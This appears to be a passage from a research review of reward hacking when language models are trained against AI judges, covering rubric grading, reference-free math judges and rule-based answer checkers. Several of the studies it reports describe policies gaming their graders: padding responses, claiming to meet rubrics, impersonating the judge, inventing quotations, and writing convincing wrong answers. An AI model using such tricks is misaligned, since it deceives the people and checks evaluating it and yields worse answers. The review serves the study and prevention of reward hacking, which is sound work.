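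Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) came closer to comparing the amount of gaming in *AlpacaFarm*, a system for testing training methods with simulated human feedback. They fine-tuned a Meta model, LLaMA 7B, to follow instructions and had it write pairs of responses to 10,000 new instructions. They then collected three kinds of labels for these pairs:

- choices by people;
- choices by GPT-4 with a single prompt;
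- choices by a pool of 13 simulated annotators, built from different models and prompts, with 25% of the choices flipped at random.

GPT-4 with a single prompt agreed with people 65% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other (66%). But the policy overoptimized when trained on human labels or noisy simulated labels, and seemed not to when trained on the single-prompt GPT-4 labels.

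The result shows that a reward model can follow a consistent labeler for longer than it can follow a crowd of people who disagree. It does not establish that GPT-4's labels were harder to game, or whether people would have seen the same steady improvement. People judged the policy trained on human labels, while GPT-4 judged the policy trained on plain GPT-4 labels, so gaming that exploited GPT-4's preferences would not have shown up as a decline.

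*Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) describes human feedback as high in noise and low in bias, and AI feedback as low in noise and high in bias. If that is right, human labeling errors are mostly random, while AI labeling errors are mostly systematic, and a policy can learn to exploit systematic errors.

Human labels may also be systematically biased. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that people often have no settled opinion when they label a response and form one on the spot from the wording and context. In two datasets of human feedback, annotators' inconsistent answers leaned in particular directions instead of cancelling out. Removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by more than 13 points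 on a 100-point scale. A policy could learn to exploit this bias as readily as an AI labeler's.

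## Weak and strong AI judges grading with rubrics

An AI judge told only to pick the better response may favour length or a confident tone. To get more specific verdicts, many developers now give the judge a rubric, a checklist for each prompt, and have it decide whether the response meets each item. This extends reinforcement learning to tasks with no single right answer, such as medical advice.

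Grading with a rubric can fail in two ways. In a judge failure, the judge credits a criterion that the response does not meet. In a rubric-design failure, the judge applies the rubric correctly, but the rubric omits something important. A more accurate judge can prevent only judge failures. Mahmoud and colleagues designed their experiments to measure the two failures separately.

### From checklist to reward

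Each criterion has a weight w, which is positive if the criterion describes something desirable and negative if it describes something undesirable. The judge sets g to 1 if the response fits the description and to 0 if it does not. The reward is then

R = [Σ w·g over desirable criteria + Σ |w|·(1 − g) over undesirable criteria] / Σ |w| over all criteria

and lies between 0 and 1. Suppose a parent asks about a baby's fever, and an invented rubric gives 5 points for advising urgent care, 3 for listing three warning signs and −2 for recommending an unnecessary test. A response that only lists the warning signs scores (3 + 2)/10 = 0.5. If the judge mistakes a vague remark about doctors for advice to seek urgent care, the score rises to 1.

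Mahmoud and colleagues trained with rubrics in which every weight was positive, so a false statement did not lower the policy's reward unless some criterion asked for accuracy.

### One policy, two judges

Mahmoud and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter chat model from Alibaba, on either 12,519 medical prompts or 19,806 science prompts, each with its own rubric. Within each domain, the two arms differed only in the judge. The weak judge was GPT-4o-mini. The strong judge was GPT-OSS-120B, a larger OpenAI model that costs much more to run.

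The reference panel of GPT-5.4 (OpenAI), Gemini 3 Pro (Google) and Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) graded the same responses with the same rubrics.

Every 25 training steps, the researchers calculated an exploitation rate on 300 test prompts. They took the criteria that the training judge credited now but had not credited 25 steps earlier, and calculated the share, by weight, that all three panel members rejected. If the judge newly credits 20 equally weighted criteria and the whole panel rejects 8 of them, the rate is 40%. Mahmoud and colleagues regard the rate as a lower bound because it leaves out criteria that only one or two panel members rejected.

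| | Weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) | Strong judge (GPT-OSS-120B) |
|---|---|---|
| **Medical** | | |
| Agreement with the panel before training | 82.9% | 92.1% |
| Criteria wrongly credited before training | 10.3% | 4.8% |
| Exploitation rate during training | 39% → 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| **Science** | | |
| Agreement with the panel before training | 75.8% | 92.1% |
| Criteria wrongly credited before training | 19.8% | 5.5% |
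| Exploitation rate during training | 63% → 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The share of wrongly credited criteria is out of all criteria, not just those the response failed to meet, so it is lower than the false-positive rates in earlier sections.

As with false-positive rates, the rise in the share of bad credits is better evidence of gaming than its level. Part of the level also reflects chance variation between responses, because a criterion that disappears at one checkpoint and returns at the next counts as new again. With the weak judge, the share grew by 26 percentage points in medicine and 12 in science, while the training reward kept climbing and the panel's reward levelled off. Policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters, trained on the medical prompts with the weak judge, also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points. Each setting had only one training run, so the variation in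 these rates between runs is unknown.

The researchers also tested the medical policies on 1,000 conversations from HealthBench, an OpenAI test with rubrics written by physicians. GPT-4.1 did the grading.

| Training step | Weak judge | Strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.214 | 0.214 |
| 200 | 0.293 | 0.303 |
| 350 | 0.285 | 0.319 |
| 450 | 0.277 | 0.316 |

The policy trained with the weak judge improved for 200 steps and then lost part of its gain. The paper reports the loss as 25% of the gain, but the scores in its table work out to about 19%. The policy trained with the strong judge stayed close to its best score.

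Developers without a panel may be able to detect the turning point from the policy itself. Mahmoud and colleagues put the rubric in the policy's prompt, had the policy write ten answers, and measured how much less probable those answers became when the rubric was removed. This drop shrinks as the policy learns to write such answers without seeing the rubric. With the weak judge, it stopped shrinking within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's reward, while nothing in the training reward indicated a problem.

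### What the judges wrongly credited

The weak judge gave about seven times as many wrong credits as the strong one. To classify all 53,447 cases, the researchers had GPT-5.4 describe why the judge had erred in each, and a smaller model sort the descriptions:

- **Partial answers (36.0%):** the criterion required several things and the response supplied only some of them.
- **Unstated content (34.6%):** the judge inferred a claim or explanation that the response did not contain.
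- **Loose matches (29.4%):** the response covered the right topic, or a related idea, but did not make the required claim.

The mix of mistakes was nearly the same for both judges, in both domains and throughout training. The strong judge therefore seems to have made the same kinds of mistakes as the weak judge, but fewer of them. Some of the similarity may come from the classification, because one model described every case.

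*OPD Before RL* (2026) describes a more blatant form of judge failure. During rubric training, a policy's responses increasingly included claims that they satisfied the rubric, and the judge could still give them high scores when they lacked the requested derivation or explanation. By step 600, all eight responses received full marks for 41.2% of prompts, so the policy could learn nothing from the rubric score on those prompts.

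### Better rubric scores, worse answers

Mahmoud and colleagues then compared the medical policy trained with the strong judge to the starting model. The panel of three models preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the starting model on 78.4% when it judged without them.

The panel also rated each quality from 1 to 7 without the rubric:

| | Starting model | Trained policy |
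|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

A stronger judge reduced the damage without preventing it. The overall rating fell by 2.26 points with the weak judge and 0.95 with the strong one in medicine, and by 1.65 and 0.31 in science. (These figures come from a separate analysis, so the medical one differs slightly from the table.)

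Criteria that reward a response for including something, such as "Lists at least three symptoms of X", made up 90.2% of the rubrics' weight, and criteria about avoiding errors or unwanted content made up 8.6%. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that responses met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of avoidance criteria they met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Responses also grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters and contained more false claims. Mahmoud and colleagues present the link between the rubrics' balance and these changes as a correlation, since they did not train a policy on rubrics with a different balance.

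Another comparison confirms that a judge's accuracy on individual criteria does not prevent padding. *Judging the Judges* (Liu, Harrington and colleagues, 2026) trained the same 4-billion-parameter model with each of five judges, using the same rubrics. After training with GPT-OSS-120B, 97% of responses reached a 4,000-character limit, compared with 43% for GPT-4o-mini and 4% before training. The GPT-OSS-120B policy scored 0.208 on a HealthBench sample that cut off longer answers, below the model's 0.266 before training. The judges gave one overall rating for the whole rubric, and GPT-4o-mini graded the test, so this result does not contradict the ranking of the two judges on single criteria. Penalizing length during training shortened the GPT-4o-mini policy's responses from 3,869 to 1,815 characters and raised its score from 0.296 to 0.314.

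### Missing criteria or the way points add up

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give an example of a missing criterion in *Rubric Armor*. A rubric for a question about the capital of France checked only the name of the city, so a response that placed Paris in Asia received full marks. To fix such gaps before training starts, they have one model write bad responses that pass the rubric and another revise the rubric until those responses fail.

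But a policy can also exploit a rubric that contains the right criteria. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes much of the problem to adding up points, which lets a policy make up for missing the most important advice by earning easier points. Training Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics raised its score on HealthBench's detailed criteria for each question from 26.6 to 32.1. Its score on the HealthBench criteria that physicians had agreed on, such as whether the response clearly states an emergency referral, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When a user wrote "My baby has a fever", the trained policy replied with more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case.

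The researchers checked the incentive before training by editing the untrained model's answers. Mentioning a specific medical item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9 points. They then grouped the criteria without changing their wording and gave credit for a group only if the response met every criterion in it. This recovered about a third of the lost score on the physicians' criteria, while shortening the answers by 42% recovered almost none of it.

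A fuller version of the method also added conditions that cancel a group's credit, such as delaying urgent care. It reached 36.8 on the physicians' criteria, still far below the untrained model's 54.1. Grouping therefore explains part of the decline, and the rest may come from gaps in the rubrics or other parts of training.

### Biases planted in the judge

In these experiments, the researchers inferred gaming from disagreements between judges. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* uses a more controlled setup, adding a known bias to the reward. One judge grades the response with the rubric, and a second adds a bonus of 0.5 if the response has a particular feature: certain words, a blessing, praise for itself or a fixed format. The rubric score without the bonus serves as the gold reward.

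The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with each of the four biases on two datasets, one for instruction following and one for health questions. The policy learned to exploit the bias in six of the eight settings, starting between steps 68 and 478. It did not learn to add blessings when following instructions or to use the fixed format for health questions, perhaps because it rarely did either at the start, so training had little to reinforce.

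The policy found a bias sooner if the rewarded feature already appeared more often in successful answers. The researchers measured this over the first 60 steps with an odds ratio, which is above 1 when the feature is more common in successful answers. Within each dataset, biases with higher ratios always took over earlier. On health questions, blessings had a ratio of 1.02 and took over from step 68, while self-praise had a ratio of 0.57 and took over from step 460. Each dataset had only three settings, but the pattern held when the researchers changed the size of the bonus.

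Each bias led to a lower HealthBench score than training without the bonus. The starting model scored 42.8, and training on the plain rubric score raised this to 47.4. The policy that learned to praise itself fell to 36.1, below the starting model. The policies that learned to use blessings and favoured words reached 43.2 and 44.4, so they missed most of the improvement.

The researchers also built an AI agent to detect from the training log when gaming began, without access to the bonus or the gold reward. By comparing early and late responses, it found all six cases, with errors totaling 120 steps. Two simpler monitors that looked at each checkpoint separately missed three cases each. The test covered only runs in which gaming occurred, so it does not show how often the agent would raise a false alarm.

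### Rubric Dropout and the argument from diverging curves

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) studied the biases that a real judge already has. They trained Qwen3 models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and a gold judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, both graded the policy's answers to new questions.

On medical questions, the largest policy's gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while its proxy score rose to 72%. The gap between the two scores widened from 29 to 44 points. On science questions, the gold score fell about 22 points from its peak.

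The researchers argue that a fixed bias in either judge cannot explain why the gold score falls while the proxy score rises, because a constant error moves the whole curve up or down without changing its direction. Suppose the true quality of the answers rises from 30 to 32 to 34. A gold judge that is always 5 points too harsh would give scores of 25, 27 and 29, which still rise.

But an error that changes with the responses can produce such a split. Suppose the policy's true scores rise from 30 to 32 to 34, but the gold judge deducts nothing at first, then 4 points and then 8 as the answers grow longer. Its scores are then 30, 28 and 26. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this limit and offer other evidence of gaming. Late in training, the policy's answers consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every science answer reached the length limit. This evidence makes a real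 loss of quality likely, but it does not show how much of the measured fall that loss explains.

The proposed remedy, Rubric Dropout, removes a random 30–50% of the criteria from the reward at each training step. Responses to the same prompt lose the same criteria, so their scores stay comparable. A trick that satisfies one generic criterion, such as "well-organized", then earns reward only some of the time. For the largest policy, dropping about half the criteria raised the average gold score late in training from 28.2% to 30.1% in medicine and from 50.4% to 57.4% in science. The best scores during training hardly changed, and the gold score still fell after its peak, so dropout slowed the gaming but didn't stop it.

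Most settings were run only once. The researchers repeated one, the 4-billion-parameter policy on medical questions with half the criteria dropped. The first run averaged 26.2%, which the paper compares with 23.2% without dropout, but the second averaged 23.1%. The gain on science questions with the largest policy is more than twice the 3.1-point difference between these two runs, but several of the smaller gains could be chance.

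### AI judges as the gold measure

All these experiments rely on AI judges for their gold scores. The rubric-free comparison by Mahmoud and colleagues depends partly on the instructions to its panel of judges, which told them to pay special attention to factual errors and to score a long list with several mistakes lower than a short, accurate answer. That is a reasonable standard for medical advice, but it favours the starting model's shorter responses.

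*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports a check with two other judges, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.6-luna, which compared answers without rubrics. On medical questions, both preferred the untrained model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro in 65.7% of pairs and GPT-5.6-luna in 93.6%. On science questions, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred it in 1.2% of pairs and GPT-5.6-luna in 90.3%. The reversal in medicine therefore holds across several judges, but in science the result can depend on the judge.

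Three AI judges are worth fewer than three independent ones because they tend to make the same mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges, which made them worth about 3.5 independent ones. At the same correlation, the usual formula, n / (1 + (n − 1) × correlation), gives about 2.1 for a panel of three. The correlation was higher among the most accurate judges, even those from different companies. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports a similar result for nine judges, and the best of them did better alone than the panel did.

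Shared errors also affect the comparison of weak and strong judges. According to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), errors overlap more between accurate models and between models from the same developer. OpenAI made both training judges and GPT-5.4, one of the panel members. If GPT-5.4 repeats a training judge's mistake, the panel doesn't unanimously reject the credit, so the exploitation rate doesn't count it. If GPT-5.4 shares more errors with GPT-OSS-120B than with the weaker GPT-4o-mini, the rate understates gaming more for the strong judge, and the real difference between the arms is smaller than reported.

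A policy can also learn to fool the gold judge. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which policies gamed training judges of every size that answered without reasoning. When the training judges reasoned first, their scores no longer diverged from the gold judge's in the same way, because the policy's responses misled the gold judge too. A small gap between training and gold scores can therefore mean either that the policy isn't gaming the training judge or that its responses mislead both judges.

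Mahmoud and colleagues compared their judges with medical and science experts on about 3,200 verdicts in each field. They measured agreement with macro-F1, a score out of 100 that gives equal weight to identifying met and unmet criteria.

| | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimous panel | 80.5 | 80.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong judge) | 80.2 | 80.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini (weak judge) | 76.3 | 74.5 |

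The experts' verdicts support the ranking of the two training judges, but not the assumption that the panel is more accurate than the strong judge. The panel rejected 15–21% of the strong judge's new credits in medicine, but either may be right, so this is weak evidence of gaming. The finding for the weak judge is more secure, because its exploitation rate rose during training and the policy's HealthBench score fell. The experts graded answers from GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, so their verdicts do not show how accurate the panel is on the trained policies' long answers.

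## AI judges that cannot see the answer, compared with a correct-answer reward

Mathematics problems with a single numerical answer leave little doubt about the gold measure, because a program can check the final number against an answer key. Researchers can hide the key from an AI judge, train one policy on the judge's verdicts and another on the key, and count how many wrong answers the judge accepts as training goes on. Most experiments of this kind come from 2026 preprints and use small models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. One Google DeepMind experiment used a far more capable policy.

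### Twelve pairs of policy and judge

Wang trained two policies, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on GSM8K, a set of school word problems. After imitating 2,000 worked solutions, the smaller policy solved 33% of 200 held-out test problems and the larger one solved 61%. Wang then trained them with GRPO for 150 to 250 steps against eight frozen judges of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families. The smaller policy trained against seven judges and the larger against five, for 12 policy-judge pairs with two to four seeds each.

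The judge read a prompt containing the problem, the solution and a yes-or-no question about whether the final answer was correct. It wrote no reasoning. The reward was based on how much more probable "Yes" was than "No", rescaled to lie between 0 and 1.

Before training, Wang measured each judge's quality by its AUC, the probability that it scores a random right answer above a random wrong one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect judge has an AUC of 1. Depth of gaming is again the rise in the false-positive rate as a share of the largest rise possible, here averaged over steps 101 to 150. The table gives the results for the smaller policy.

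| Judge | AUC before training | Test answers accepted | Accuracy at step 150 (33% at start) | Depth of gaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.5 billion | 0.740 | 68% → 100% | 9% | 98% |
| OLMo, 1 billion | 0.759 | 62% → 100% | 2% | 99% |
| Llama, 3 billion | 0.762 | 60% → 91% | 11% | 83% |
| OLMo, 7 billion | 0.829 | 59% → 94% | 21% | 85% |
| Llama, 8 billion | 0.842 | 60% → 88% | 30% | 67% |
| Qwen, 3 billion | 0.844 | 57% → 91% | 25% | 82% |
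| Qwen, 7 billion | 0.885 | 47% → 58% | 33% | 37% |

Wang logged the acceptance rate of test answers for 11 of the 12 pairs, and it rose in all 11. The largest gain in average test accuracy for any of the 12 pairs was 0.037. This is probably an overestimate, because it is the highest of more than 20 measurements during training, and chance alone moves a score on 200 problems by about 0.035. Single runs gained up to 0.085, so small real improvements remain possible.

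### The correct-answer control

Accuracy might have stayed flat only because the training was too short or too gentle to teach anything. To check, Wang repeated the procedure with a reward of 1 for a correct final number and 0 otherwise, using two seeds per policy and a larger test set of 500 problems.

With the correct-answer reward, the larger policy's accuracy rose by 0.054 (95% interval 0.013 to 0.096). The smaller policy gained 0.022, but the interval ran from −0.015 to 0.059, and one of its two seeds lost accuracy. Flat accuracy in the smaller policy is therefore weak evidence about the judges, because the same training produced no measurable gain even with a correct reward. The fall to 2% or 9% with the weakest of the judges does count against them, since the control ended at 32%, about where it began.

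With the larger policy, the control ended at 65% accuracy on the 200 problems that all the arms shared, compared with 61% for the arm with the 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge and 43% for the arm with the 1.5-billion-parameter one. The control clearly beat the arm with the smaller judge, but it led the other by only about eight problems. The same rule both rewarded the control and measured its accuracy, so this design could not detect a policy that exploits the rule.

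### Why accuracy on training samples rose

Accuracy looked better on the answers that the policies wrote during training. It rose in 11 of the 12 pairs before falling again. For the larger policy and the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge, it rose from 51% to 74%.

Most of this rise was sampling sharpening. During training, the policy picks each token at random according to its probabilities, so its eight answers to a problem differ. On the test, it always takes the most probable token (greedy decoding). One bad random pick can make an answer wrong, so the smaller policy began with about 22% of its training samples right, compared with 33% on the test.

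Training that makes a policy's already likely tokens more probable narrows the gap between its greedy and sampled accuracy without teaching it any mathematics. In a hypothetical example, a policy solves a problem with greedy decoding but gets it right in only 4 of 10 random samples. If training raises this to 8 of 10, its sampled accuracy on that problem doubles, while its greedy answer stays the same.

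Wang tested the explanation by running the starting policies and the step-50 policies on the same held-out problems with both sampled and greedy decoding. With the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge, sampled accuracy rose by 0.13 for the smaller policy and 0.23 for the larger, while greedy accuracy rose by 0.004 and 0.035. Most of the gain in sampled accuracy came from problems the policy already solved with greedy decoding. The correct-answer control showed the same pattern at step 50, so sharpening is not a sign of gaming.

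When Wang remeasured the starting policies, they scored 31% and 58% instead of 33% and 61%, and Wang did not find the cause. The conclusion is the same with either set of figures, but the check covers only step 50 and four of the pairs in which training accuracy rose.

### What the judges accepted

In this experiment, at step 57, the larger policy wrote the answer about the pictures that Randy, Peter and Quincy drew. Only the last sum was wrong, and the 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge scored the answer 0.82 out of 1.

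Most accepted errors were cruder. Among 220 accepted answers from 11 of the pairs, the first mistake was a wrong plan (such as a missing step or the wrong operation) in 127 cases, an arithmetic slip in 54 and a misread quantity in 28. In one problem, Willowdale has 2,000 people, Roseville has 500 fewer than three times as many, and Sun City has 1,000 more than twice Roseville's number, so Sun City has 12,000. The smaller policy calculated 550 for Roseville and 1,550 for Sun City, and the judge accepted the answer.

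The starting policy had already made mistakes like these. Both of its sampled answers to the Sun City problem were wrong, and the judge rejected one (7,000) but accepted the other (14,500). Training made fluent wrong solutions of a kind the policy already produced more common and raised their scores. The policies did not pad their answers, unlike policies trained on rubrics, which often did. In the pairs where the judge was at least as large as the policy, the accepted wrong answers were shorter on average than the rejected ones.

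### Judge quality or the gap between judge and policy

There are two competing explanations for why some judges are gamed sooner and more deeply than others. One is that gaming depends on how far the judge's ability exceeds the policy's. The other is that it depends on how good the judge is, whatever policy it scores. If the first is right, developers who expect policies to improve faster than judges would have more reason to worry.

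Across the 12 pairs, the rank correlation between the judge's AUC before training and the depth of gaming was −0.69. A value of −1 would mean that every better judge had shallower gaming than every worse one, and 0 would mean that the two rankings were unrelated. The 95% interval runs from −0.94 to −0.14, so judge quality very likely has some bearing on depth. Larger judges also held up better than smaller ones within each of the three families.

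Wang tested the explanations by comparing policy-judge pairs for which they make opposite predictions. The gap is the judge's AUC minus the policy's accuracy, both converted to log-odds. It was 2.40 for the smaller policy with the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge and 1.49 for the larger policy with the 7-billion-parameter one. If the gap were the deciding factor, gaming should have come later in the first pair. Instead, the false-positive rate in that pair covered half of its possible rise by about step 26, compared with step 90 in the other, and gaming ended up twice as deep. Another such comparison gave a similar result.

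Twelve pairs are still not enough to tell whether the gap or the judge's quality is the better explanation. With only two policies, the gap is the judge's quality minus one of two constants, so both explanations rank the pairs in much the same order. Depth correlated with the gap at −0.30, more weakly than with judge quality, but the 95% interval for the difference between the correlations reaches zero. The pairs also share judges and policies, so they are not independent, and the true uncertainty is greater than the intervals show. For the speed of gaming, neither correlation differed clearly from zero.

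Judge quality also doesn't fully explain the depth of gaming. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge and the 8-billion-parameter Llama judge had almost the same AUC, yet gaming reached a depth of 82% with one and 67% with the other. To find a better predictor, Wang screened eight other measurements on the first eight pairs and tested the most promising on three new judges. It ordered two of the three comparisons between these judges correctly, while AUC ordered all three correctly. A random ordering of three judges is fully correct one time in six, so the test is only weak evidence about which measurement predicts better.

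Only one judge was smaller than its policy, a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model paired with the larger policy. In practice it was hardly weaker than the policy, solving 58.5% of the test problems compared with the policy's 61%. The policy began gaming this judge no earlier than the 1.5-billion-parameter one, and gaming reached nearly the maximum depth with both.

Wang studied one task, using judges that gave one-word answers. Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model, ran the computations and wrote the manuscript. Wang reports checking all the figures and numbers.

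### Wrong answers that pass with other judges

In the main experiment of *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026), a single Qwen3 model wrote four answers to each GSM8K training problem and judged them itself without the answer key. Zhou then trained the model with DPO to favour the answers it had accepted over those it had rejected. Zhou ran this whole cycle twice.

Zhou also deliberately kept the model's accuracy low by switching off its reasoning and requiring a short answer in a fixed format. On the full test of 1,319 problems, the 4-billion-parameter model passed 72% of its own answers before training and 94% afterwards, averaged over three seeds, while its accuracy stayed at about 20%.

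To test whether the model had only become a more lenient judge as it trained, Zhou froze the judge in its starting state and had it score the answers the model gave to 128 problems before and after training. The frozen judge accepted 65% of the earlier wrong answers and 89% of the later ones, so the wrong answers had become more convincing.

In a control experiment, Zhou kept the training method and data the same but replaced the judge's verdicts with a reward for exactly matching the answer key. The gap between the judge's pass rate and accuracy changed by less than 0.01, and accuracy rose by 0.03. In the matching arm trained on the judge's verdicts, the pass rate rose by 0.14 while accuracy stayed flat. The judge's reward therefore caused the inflated pass rate, although the correct-answer reward improved accuracy only slightly.

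The size of the gap depends heavily on accuracy, because the pass rate can exceed accuracy by at most one minus accuracy. At an accuracy of 21%, the gap could be at most 79 points, and Zhou observed about 74. When the same model could reason, it solved 84% of a related set of problems, so the gap could be at most 16 points, and it was 9 after training. Yet the judge still accepted 54% of the wrong answers in that run. The gap was small because there were few wrong answers, so a small gap does not mean that a judge is hard to game.

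Zhou then tested whether other judges, none of them used in training, would accept the same errors. The table shows the share of wrong answers that each judge accepted in one of the three runs.

| Judge | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 4 billion (the policy's own judge) | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen3, 14 billion | 57% | 77% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 76% | 92% |
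| Qwen3 4 billion, Llama and Gemma all accept | 44% | 55% |

Acceptance rose for every judge, but much less for Llama than for the policy's own judge, so the policy exploited some errors that the model families share and some specific to Qwen. Averaged over three seeds, unanimous acceptance rose further, to 65%. Wang saw weaker transfer. Answers that passed the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen judge seldom fooled a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, while answers that passed the larger Qwen judges fooled it to some extent.

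Using the strict panel as the training reward did not help. When Zhou rewarded only answers that all three families accepted, the share of wrong answers that passed all three rose from 41% to 73%. The share accepted by the 14-billion-parameter Qwen judge, which had no part in the reward, rose from 56% to 85%. As with ensembles of reward models, requiring agreement could not remove errors that all the members shared.

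The result was less consistent with another policy. Five runs used Gemma 3, a 12-billion-parameter Google model, as both policy and judge. The pass rate rose by 16 to 21 points in three runs and did not rise in the other two, while accuracy stayed flat in all five. Someone who did only one run could therefore have concluded either that this judge was easy to game or that it was safe.

### Making the judge answer first

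Zhou argues that these judges fail because seeing the policy's answer anchors their judgment. A judge told to recompute the solution still accepted 72% of the trained policy's wrong answers. When Zhou made the judge write down its own answer before comparing it with the policy's, the rate fell to 1.2%. The judge solved 93% of the problems without seeing the policy's answer.

This independent solution also rejected wrong answers when used as a training reward. Across three seeds, it accepted none of about 380, and accuracy again stayed flat.

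Anchoring may not account for the whole improvement. In the Gemma runs, Zhou gave the ordinary judge 256 tokens for its verdict and the independent solver 2,048 tokens with reasoning switched on, so some of the benefit there could come from the extra reasoning.

The method also works only when the judge can solve the problem, because the judge in effect grades against its own answer. Zhou tested this on programming problems by having a judge choose the best of 16 candidate programs. With an 8-billion-parameter judge, answering first cut the gap between the judge's approval and the programs' true pass rate from 0.38 to 0.23. With a 1.7-billion-parameter judge, whose own solutions were mostly wrong, the gap grew from 0.59 to 0.64. The judge's own answer is least reliable on tasks where the policy has become better than the judge, which is where developers would most want its help.

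### A judge weaker than its policy

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, studied that situation by training a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class policy on competition-style mathematics problems, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the frozen judge. The judge solved about 67% of the validation problems itself. The policy started slightly below that rate and soon exceeded it. For each response, the researchers sampled the judge's verdict eight times and used the share of favourable verdicts as the reward.

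When the policy was trained on the judge's reward, its accuracy in mathematics rose at first and then fell while the reward kept rising, the same pattern that Gao and colleagues had found with learned reward models. At their best points, the policies trained this way averaged 72.6% on new problems over three runs, compared with 77.3% for a single run trained on the answer key. The researchers used the answer key to find those best points. A developer without an answer key would not know when to stop training and could end up with a much worse policy.

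The policy also gamed the judge more directly than in Wang's runs. It learned to insert remarks in the judge's voice, write in an authoritative tone and declare problems flawed. About 90% of its responses impersonated the judge by 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%. Meanwhile, the judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

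Tricks like these work on any problem, whereas a mathematical method helps only with some. That may explain why the judge's reward rose almost as much on new problems as on training problems, while the answer-key reward rose much more on training problems. Kenton and colleagues take this as a warning that a few exploitable prompts could have wide effects.

They state that gaming gets worse when the judge is weaker than the policy, which is the gap explanation Wang set out to test. To support this, they disabled the judge's reasoning and limited its reply to fewer than 50 words, and the policy gamed it sooner. Because the policy was the same, this both made the judge worse and widened the gap, so the result is consistent with either one being the cause.

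As a remedy, they trained the policy both to solve the problem and to criticize the solution, with the critic earning more reward the less the judge favoured the solver. Peak accuracy rose to 74.7%, which closed about 45% of the gap between training on the judge's reward and training on the correct answers, and accuracy held steady with further training. However, the critic also gamed the judge. Without a word limit, it won by writing long critiques. With a limit, it still learned to nitpick and, against the weakened judge, to invent quotations.

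In the blog post *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, which has the same title as the paper, Brown-Cohen and Kenton write that every policy they trained alone on a judge's reward learned to game it. They suggest that strong enough optimization will find flaws in any fixed source of reward, however intelligent. Their experiments support this for one family of judges on one kind of task.

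### Predicting which flaw a policy will find

Training can reinforce a response only if the policy writes it, so knowing a judge's flaws is not enough to predict which of them will matter. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, therefore multiplied how often the policy produces a given empty or manipulative answer by how often the judge accepts it, measuring both rates before training. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a policy writes 256 responses per step. A trick that appears in 4% of them and is accepted 60% of the time receives about six rewards per step. One that appears in 1% and is accepted 90% of the time receives about two, so the first should spread sooner, even though the judge rejects it more often.

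The product correctly identified the first trick to take hold in all 12 main runs where gaming occurred. The judge's acceptance rate alone identified it in six. All 12 runs were on hard problems, where a policy seldom earns a reward honestly, so GRPO gives each accepted trick a larger weight. A judge's overall accuracy poorly predicted whether a trick would spread. The more accurate of two related judges was gamed in more runs.

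Unlike Wang's and Zhou's judges, these judges saw the correct answer, and the policy had only 1.5 billion parameters. Lyu and colleagues also added the tricks to the policy's earlier training data, because without that data the policy almost never used them and did not game the judge in the control runs. Their method needs a list of tricks to count. The fluent wrong solutions that passed in Wang's experiment differ from right ones only in a step or a sum, so no simple pattern would identify them.

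## Answer-matching rules compared with model-based verifiers in mathematics

Unlike a reference-free judge, a verifier with the answer key only has to decide whether two answers mean the same thing. The same mathematical answer can be written in many forms, and a rule-based program recognizes only those its rules cover. A language model recognizes more of them, but it may also accept text that contains no answer.

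### How a program matches answers

The policy is usually prompted to put its final answer in a marked box. A rule-based verifier extracts the contents of the box, removes differences in formatting and compares the result with the answer key. The simplest verifiers check only whether the two strings match. More elaborate ones also compare numerical values, within a small tolerance, and use algebra software to check whether two expressions are equal.

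Rules can reject right answers at any of these steps. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025), each of seven islands has a 1/5 chance of holding treasure, and the question asks for the probability that exactly four do. The answer key gives 448/15625. The policy answered 0.028672, which is exactly equal, but a rule that looked for the fraction rejected it.

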